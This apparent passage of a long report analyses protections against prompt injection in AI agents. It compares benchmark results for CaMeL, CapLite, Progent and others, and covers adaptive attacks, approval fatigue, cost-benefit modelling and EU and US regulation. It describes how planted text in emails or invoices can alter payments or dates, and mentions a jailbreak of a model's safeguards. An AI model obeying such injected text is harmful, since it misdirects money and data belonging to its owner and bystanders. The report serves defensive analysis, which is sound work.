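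If the owner types "Pay $480 to Ashdown's account" and includes the account number, the assistant will therefore make the payment. If the owner types only "Pay the invoice", the assistant will ask for confirmation, because the amount and account number appear only in the email. An attacker can't add a payment or redirect one to a recipient the owner hasn't named or confirmed. Dates and free text aren't protected this way, so hostile text in the invoice could still change the payment date or the wording of a message.

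The table gives Xu and colleagues' AgentDojo results, averaged or totalled over the 15 models. Progent and DRIFT also restrict an agent's actions, but they rely on a model to help write the restrictions.

| Protection | Tasks completed when not attacked | Successful attacks in 13,935 attempts | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
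| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |

CapLite reduced successful attacks to zero but also cut the number of completed tasks by more than half. Most of this loss came from poor planning by small models. In 43% of failures, the plan left out a necessary action, while requests for confirmation accounted for only 8–12%. The researchers counted every confirmation request as a failure, although a real user could have answered it.

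They also removed parts of CapLite to see what each contributed. In tests on eight of the models, dropping the final check raised task completion by 5.6 percentage points but let 106 of 7,432 attacks succeed. When the planner could add actions after reading, 53 succeeded, because some attacks needed only values already in the user's request. For example, an owner who had typed Ashdown's account number could have ended up paying Ashdown twice.

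### False content and bad rules

None of these designs can verify whether $480 is the right amount. An injection might cause the quarantined model to output $840, or the sender might have typed $840 on the invoice. The payment would still go to an approved supplier and stay below the daily limit.

Attacks that stay close to the user's task can also get past a model that rejects more obvious ones. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, give the example of an assistant writing a workshop announcement. Planted text might get it to give the start time as 11 a.m. instead of 10 a.m. and leave the rest correct. The researchers tested fixed attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, with up to three attempts at each language task. Attacks with an unrelated aim succeeded in 3.2% of tasks, while those aiming for a plausible but incorrect answer succeeded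 in 36.7%. The study did not test hard limits, but a limit on where an announcement may be sent would not catch a wrong time in it.

Accountants can check for false invoices without relying on AI. Software can compare the invoice amount with the purchase order, and if the bank details change, a bookkeeper can phone the supplier on a number already on file. These checks work because they use information that the sender of the invoice doesn't control.

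Badly written rules are harder to notice. The browser rule in the EchoLeak case worked as configured and still let data out. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write rules and keep them up to date. Willison says he has trouble writing such rules even after two decades in application security. Labels can be wrong too. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. If someone forgot to label incoming mail, the system would trust Ashdown's invoice as much as the owner's instructions.

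### Tasks that change along the way

Protections that fix the plan in advance seem to reduce task completion only modestly on AgentDojo. Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, while using nearly three times as many tokens. Those tests used OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model than those in the CapLite study, where CaMeL did far worse.

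AgentDojo suits such designs because the agent can usually work out the steps from the request. One of its tasks is to pay a bill stored in a named file, which requires only reading the file and sending the money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require it, and also put helpful instructions in the material the agent reads, such as a message on a checkout page telling it to log in first. Suppose Ashdown's email says the invoice is now on a website and the customer needs a login code, which will arrive in a second email. The owner would want the assistant to follow those directions, but a plan written from the original request has no steps for them.

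The table shows their results with GPT-4o.

| Protection | Tasks completed when not attacked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the other three models in the main comparison. An agent that completes nothing is easy to keep secure, so its attack success rate with those models is little evidence that the protection works. DRIFT did better because it can revise its plan, but another model judges whether each change is acceptable, which makes part of the protection probabilistic again.

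The test was somewhat harsh. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, since many would otherwise have stopped to ask. The results therefore show what a protected agent can do unattended, and it would get more done if its owner occasionally answered a question.

Later results suggest that security and flexibility are more compatible than this. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested ten defences, including ROPE, which checks whether the sensitive details of an action come from the user. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 43.3% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without protection, while ROPE reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 59.1% to 2.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task completion fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%. Several of the researchers had also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable.

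Better models should recover some of the performance lost to strict limits. With FIDES, GPT-4o completed 41% of travel tasks, while o1, a stronger reasoning model that made better use of the hidden values, completed 68%. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their protocol for several agents reduced the strongest models' performance only a little. But a better model doesn't help when the rule itself forbids the action. If the owner wants the assistant to pay whatever account an email gives, and the rule says an email may not choose the account, either the request or the rule has to change.

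Security also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the request specified. Against an unprotected GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request gave all the details, 63.9% when it gave the action but left the model to read some details elsewhere ("pay the invoice"), and 87.5% when the model had to read even the action elsewhere ("do whatever the emails in my inbox need").

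AgentDojo can also exaggerate how much an attack reduces an agent's usefulness. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that in the bill-paying task, the planted text replaced the payment details, so no agent could have paid the bill correctly, even if it resisted the planted instruction.

### Have attackers tried hard enough?

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues warned that limits outside the model could fail under adaptive attack, as defences inside the model had when Nasr and colleagues tested them, even though those defences had seemed strong. Developers had tested CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems mainly against fixed lists of attacks. Progent's developers had tried adaptive attacks on their own system, but nobody had run a standard, independent test of all these systems with attackers who knew the rules.

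Narisetty and colleagues ran their own small test of Progent, using a weak open model with seven billion parameters. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent was no more successful, with a rate of 2.6%. They interpret this result cautiously because they tried only one handwritten design, and the changes meant to get it past Progent may have made it less persuasive to the agent. With Progent, task completion under attack also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

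AutoDojo has since provided some of the missing evidence. Its automated attacker rewrites its attacks based only on which attempts succeed. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall and let through no attacks on banking tasks with any of the five models, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of them. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it cut the share of messaging tasks completed from 95.2% to 23.8%. ROPE let through 11.4% of adaptive attacks on messaging tasks with GPT-4o-mini. Ma and colleagues argue that neither system should be vulnerable to clever wording if its rules are right, so the most likely explanation is a gap in ROPE's rules. The attacker in these tests had no information about which defence it faced, so they still aren't the test Narisetty and colleagues want.

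Adaptive testing of a hard limit shows something different from adaptive testing of a trained model. If fixed code refuses every account that isn't on the supplier list, an attacker can't change the result by rewording an email, however many times they try. Xu and colleagues make this argument for CapLite, and two attacks they wrote specifically against its design also failed. But a determined attacker would look for a mislabelled source, a tool the rules don't cover, or a model that helps write the rules, so these parts most need adaptive testing. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated some indirect leaks of this kind in their own system.

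### Asking the user

Most of these designs leave the decision to a person when their rules don't resolve it. The software can guarantee that no payment goes out until someone has pressed "approve", but not that they read the request first.

Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and that approval would then fail badly as a security measure. CaMeL's developers also list user fatigue among its limitations. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, and a careful person would have approved them too, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But people have little reason to keep reading requests when nearly every one should be approved.

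Asking for permission less often should help. Anthropic said in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission requests by 84% in its own use of Claude Code, because the agent no longer needed permission for actions that could do no harm outside the sandbox. Similarly, the owner's assistant could pay Ashdown's usual account and ask only when the account number changes.

The content of the request matters too. The owner may quickly approve a request that says only "Approve payment to Ashdown Paper?", but a warning such as "This account number differs from the one you paid last month" gives them a reason to phone the supplier. Ordinary software should write that message from the actual payment order and the firm's records, because a hijacked model could misdescribe the payment.

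Meta is looking into having other AI systems handle some approvals. They wouldn't get bored as human reviewers can, but an attacker might be able to fool them, so approval would become a probabilistic safeguard.

### What a proof can cover

All these guarantees assume that the software enforcing them has no serious bugs. Narisetty and colleagues trace the designs to the reference monitor, a 1972 idea for a component that checks every access to a system. The component must be impossible to bypass, protected from tampering, and small enough to verify.

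AI is greatly reducing the work such verification takes. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. A small program can check that each step of such a proof follows the rules, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. This kind of work used to take years; the proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

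Each proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a particular library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such a proof is useful for the library that opens Ashdown's attachment, since attackers often exploit memory errors, but it doesn't show that the library reads the amount correctly.

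The proofs also don't cover the model. To prove that an assistant never obeys a hostile instruction, someone would have to define precisely which instructions are hostile, which is hard because the same sentence may be an attack in one email and a reasonable request in another. Defining what the payment software must do is much easier. A proof could show that it never pays an account missing from the supplier list, whatever the model outputs. Someone would still have to check that the account listed under Ashdown's name belongs to Ashdown.

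## How strict should protection be?

Hard limits can cap the damage a hijacked agent does, but they also stop some of the work its owner wanted done. Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how often attacks succeed, how much harm they could do and how much useful work the limit prevents. People who agree that prompt injection has no fix still disagree about which limits are worthwhile.

### The argument for strictness

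Several security bodies and researchers hold parts of the following argument:

1. No known method removes prompt injection from language models in general.
2. Attackers can retry cheaply and reuse an attack that works.
3. The harm from a successful attack grows with the agent's access.
4. So limits that do not depend on the model should cap the harm.

The first premise has the widest support. David C of the NCSC, OpenAI, and Bruce Schneier (on his blog, Schneier on Security) all hold some version of it. The evidence that no current model is immune is much stronger than the evidence that no future model could be. The argument needs only the claim about current models, because those are the ones people are connecting to their mailboxes. But a weakness that nobody can remove may still be exploited rarely enough to tolerate, as banks tolerate some card fraud.

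That is why the second premise matters. Extra attempts greatly raised the attacker's success rate in the test of Claude Opus 4.5 that The Decoder reported, and an attacker can also send one message to many people. But repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice. David C expects attackers to need practice, and advises operators to log an agent's tool calls and investigate the ones that fail. OpenAI's retraining also shortens the time an attack keeps working, though it doesn't protect the first victims. The premise therefore holds best for attacks on large numbers of people, and less well for an attack on one closely monitored company.

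For the third premise, Poireault cites OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel's view that an injection that once produced a bad answer can now set off a chain of real actions. The number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to the harm it could do, since one tool that makes payments can do more damage than twenty that read public web pages. Agents also tend to be more useful when they have more access.

OWASP advises designing the surrounding system as if someone will eventually fool the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine. David C recommends that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's, a rule taken from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant that had read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger was allowed to do. This would be very secure, but it would rule out much of what people want from an email assistant.

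Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security said that until agents have clearer boundaries, it is reasonable to doubt that the trade-off of using such agents makes sense for everyday users (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

OpenAI accepts the first premise but relies more on finding attacks before criminals do, retraining its models and adding layers of safeguards. It says that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". Its position is consistent, because the three premises do not establish that a cap prevents enough harm to justify its drawbacks, which is true of only some agents.

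### The argument against it

One objection is that probabilistic safeguards are becoming good enough. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) defends this approach for jailbreaks. The company tries to make each jailbreak either narrow or very hard to find, and uses monitoring to catch those that succeed. Layered safeguards have also done well against prompt injection in browsers, and The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 might have solved the problem there. If so, a hard limit on that browser agent would make it less useful and prevent very little.

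But Anthropic's coding agents looked almost as secure until Gray Swan tested them with a stronger attacker. An operator who relies on a measured attack success rate assumes that criminals will do no better than the testers.

The small number of recorded incidents, which opponents can also cite, is weak evidence in either direction, as the dispute over OWASP's ranking showed. It is an even weaker guide to the future, because agents keep gaining access and past losses came from agents that could do less.

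The loss of usefulness is a more serious objection. When tasks required the agent to change its plan, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks. Other limits reduce usefulness much less. A firm that pays the same twenty suppliers every month will hardly notice a rule that lets the agent pay only those suppliers. In other cases, the agent can do most of the work and leave the last step to a person.

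Users may also switch to less protected systems, for example by replacing an assistant that keeps asking for permission with one that never does. Governments have limited influence over some of these alternatives. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the US government's voluntary framework for AI developers leaves out open models, and quotes Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy as saying it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

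This objection is strongest for consumer products, because a company can choose software for its staff, although some staff will use their own agents anyway. One answer is to put the limits in the service the agent uses. If a bank issues keys with a daily spending limit and a list of approved accounts, these limits protect the customer whichever agent holds the key, including one running on an open model.

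Hard limits can also protect less than their designers expect. Fogel described attacks in which a list of permitted commands made the attacker's job easier, because the list already included the commands the attacker needed. Researchers have shown attacks on agents with only two of the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Anyone weighing a limit's benefits against its drawbacks should therefore measure the benefits by the losses it actually prevents.

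### Comparing the losses

Suppose an agent reads n hostile messages a year, each succeeds with probability p, and each success causes a loss of L. A limit that prevents a share s of the loss saves n × p × L × s a year on average. By this measure, the limit is worthwhile if it saves more than the value of the usefulness it takes away.

The numbers in this example are invented. The two agents each read 100 hostile messages a year, and 0.1% of these succeed, so each agent is hijacked about once in ten years. The user's time is worth $36 an hour, or one cent a second.

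| | Calendar assistant | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one hijack | $50 | $20,000 |
| Average loss per year without the limit | $5 | $2,000 |
| Limit | User approves every change | User checks every new account |
| Share of the loss prevented | 100% | 90% |
| Average saving per year | $5 | $1,800 |
| Time required per year | 1,000 approvals of 10 seconds | 50 checks of 10 minutes |
| Cost of that time | $100 | $300 |
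| Attack success rate at which the limit breaks even | 2% | 0.017% |

The calendar limit costs twenty times as much as it saves, while the payments limit saves six times its cost. With a more resistant model, the payments limit could cost more than it saves, but only if the model let through fewer than one hostile message in 6,000. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeed against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of attempts, which is about six times too high.

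The example probably understates the difference between the agents because it assumes that attacks on both are equally frequent and equally likely to succeed. Criminals have more reason to attack an agent that can send them money, and to keep improving their attacks on it.

### Why the average can mislead

Now suppose a hijack of the payments agent costs $2 million but happens only once in 1,000 years of use. The average loss is still $2,000 a year. A firm with $500,000 in reserve could survive losing $20,000 every ten years or so, but it could not survive a single $2 million loss.

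The firm would get little warning from experience. If 1,000 similar firms used the agent for a year, there would be a 37% chance that none of them suffered a hijack, assuming the risks were independent. They might all then conclude that the agent was safe and the limits were a waste of time.

Insurance normally deals with rare losses by spreading them across many customers, which works when the losses are mostly independent, as house fires usually are. But if 1,000 firms use the same model, one attack may work against many of them in the same week. In the extreme case, there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that all the firms lose $2 million at once. The average loss is the same as before, but an insurer covering all the firms would need $2 billion to pay the claims.

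A hard limit is especially valuable because it caps the loss. With a limit of $1,000 a day and a weekly check of the account, a hijacked agent can send out at most $7,000 before someone has a chance to notice. The owner can rely on that figure without knowing how often attacks succeed, provided the software enforces the limit correctly. A filter that halves attacks' success rate also halves the average loss, but leaves the worst case unchanged.

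### Matching protection to the action

Between strict limits on every agent and reliance on the model lies the option of stricter protection for agents with more access and for actions that are harder to undo. Meta's Rule of Two already does this in a simple way by requiring supervision only when an agent has all three risky properties. A finer scale might look like this:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Possible protection |
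|---|---|---|
| Summarising public web pages, with no private data | Nothing to undo, though a false summary may mislead | Trained resistance and filters |
| Moving an event in the user's own calendar | Usually | The same, plus a record of changes and an undo button |
| Paying an approved supplier | Sometimes | A spending limit and a check against the purchase order |
| Emailing private documents to a new address | No | Approval from the user, who sees the address and the files |
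| Paying a new account | Often not | Approval after checking the account through another channel |

Protection should depend on what the agent's credentials allow it to do, whatever the product is called. A calendar assistant that can invite outsiders to events may meet all of Willison's conditions for data theft, and the example's $50 loss estimate would then be far too low.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on time. A user can move a meeting back only if they notice the change before they miss the meeting, and a deleted file is recoverable only while the backup exists. Fogel therefore recommends monitoring that can stop an agent automatically and credentials that expire quickly, because an attack may be over within minutes. Limits should also apply to totals, since a hundred small payments can add up to a large one.

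The main drawback of grading protection is that someone has to classify every action and update the classification as tools change. A single strict rule is easier to check. Developers can reduce the risk of mistakes by applying the strictest protection to any unclassified tool. This would inconvenience users at first, but failing to classify a tool would then waste some of their time rather than put their savings at risk. For most general-purpose agents, this approach seems better than uniformly strict or uniformly light protection.

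### Who bears the costs and losses

When protection fails, it often harms people who had no part in choosing it. A developer pays for filters and may lose customers who find them annoying. The company that deploys an agent chooses its permissions and loses some automation if it restricts them. Users spend time approving the agent's actions. If a hijacked agent forwards a month of a user's email, much of the harm may fall on the colleagues and clients who wrote those messages and never agreed to let an agent read them.

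Suppose a firm has a one in ten chance each year of a hijack that would cost it $20,000 and its customers $80,000. A limit that prevents the hijack costs the firm $5,000 a year. It saves the firm an average of $2,000 a year and its customers $8,000, so the limit is worthwhile overall, but a firm that considers only its own money will reject it.

OpenAI leaves some of the precautions to users. It advises them to give the Atlas agent specific instructions, keep it logged out of websites when the task allows, and review its confirmation requests. Nolan also describes a "Watch mode", which requires the user to confirm sensitive actions. The advice is sensible, but most users know much less than OpenAI about when its agent is likely to fail.

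Making someone liable for a loss gives them a reason to prevent it. Developers are best placed to improve the model and disclose its attack success rates, while deploying companies usually control what it can access. A company would have less reason to take an unnecessary payment tool away from its agent if only developers were liable, and developers would have less reason to fix or disclose weaknesses if only deploying companies were. Dividing liability according to what each could have prevented makes more sense, although courts would often struggle to work out which failure caused a loss.

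The law already holds companies responsible for some mistakes their AI systems make. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot. No attacker was involved, so the decision does not settle who should pay after a hijack. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026. It entitles people to compensation for injuries, damaged property and the destruction of data they did not use for work, but does not itself cover purely financial losses such as a stolen payment.

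### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned data, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so the act does not prescribe hard limits.

These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products, and explains that the delay allows time to publish technical standards. David C's example of a recruiter's tool that follows instructions hidden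 in a CV would therefore fall under the cybersecurity duty from December 2027, though an ordinary email assistant generally would not.

The act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and the amendment left their dates unchanged, according to a timeline by SAIG. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for violations since 2 August 2026.

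A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This resembles RAND's security levels, but developers have some freedom to set their own goal. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

Neither set of duties directly determines how much access a company may give its email agent. Other EU laws partly fill this gap. The General Data Protection Regulation already requires organisations to protect personal data in proportion to the risk, and manufacturers have their reporting duty under the Cyber Resilience Act.

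### The June 2026 order

The US government imposed a much stricter form of protection on 12 June 2026, when it barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so that evening it withdrew both models from everyone, three days after their release.

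The order's stated reason was the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes a copy of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which raised this concern about China, Russia and other countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence.

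Lutnick's letter probably named a risk without giving the facts behind it, which would explain why other accounts seem to contradict the one above. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details.

Amazon's report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order, but the letter did not give this as the reason. The two sides disagreed about what happened next. According to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, claimed that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an unnamed official calling the controls "a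 last resort". Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that revealed minor flaws. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

Critics suspected that the order was retaliation, because the government and Anthropic were already in conflict over the company's refusal to allow some military uses of its models. The process behind the order did little to ease that suspicion. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export controls bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

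The legal basis was also uncertain. Export controls had not previously covered remote use of software, and officials had told companies so in three advisory opinions. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the government lacked this power. Rozenshtein nevertheless found the legal framework plausible on its face. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

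On 26 June, the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had added the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. It also promised to give the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and to warn it promptly about significant jailbreaks.

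Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, since every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. A rule that treated every jailbreak alike probably would have that effect. But Sacks described the jailbreak in this case as making a cyber weapon operable, so the government may have been applying a higher threshold than Anthropic suggested. Outsiders could not tell which threshold it used because there was no published standard.

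The order also cut off American hospitals and security teams from the models. It was meant to block only certain foreign users, but Anthropic's software could not distinguish them from other users. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the order. A limit works much better when it depends on something software can check, such as an account number or membership of an approved organisation.

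### US rules in December 2026

An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process in which developers can give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before they share it with trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the order explicitly bars the government from turning this process into a mandatory licensing requirement. In August, the government reportedly completed a framework for the process but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The June withdrawal supports that view, because it showed developers what the government may do if they decline to cooperate.

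On 3 December, the government's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of a separate accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January.

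Congress is considering three bills that would write government powers over frontier models into law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations for testing.

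The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strictest proposal. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet government safety standards, and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That liability could shift some losses away from bystanders, but it is unclear whether it would cover hijacked agents, because the attacker intends the action even though the developer does not. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

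Rozenshtein argued in June that if the government wants to switch models off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process for doing so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed something similar days before the order, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The bills could provide such a process for dangerous models. But Hashim and colleagues describe the bills as focusing on developers and model releases, so a company connecting an agent to its bank account would still have to choose most of the limits itself.
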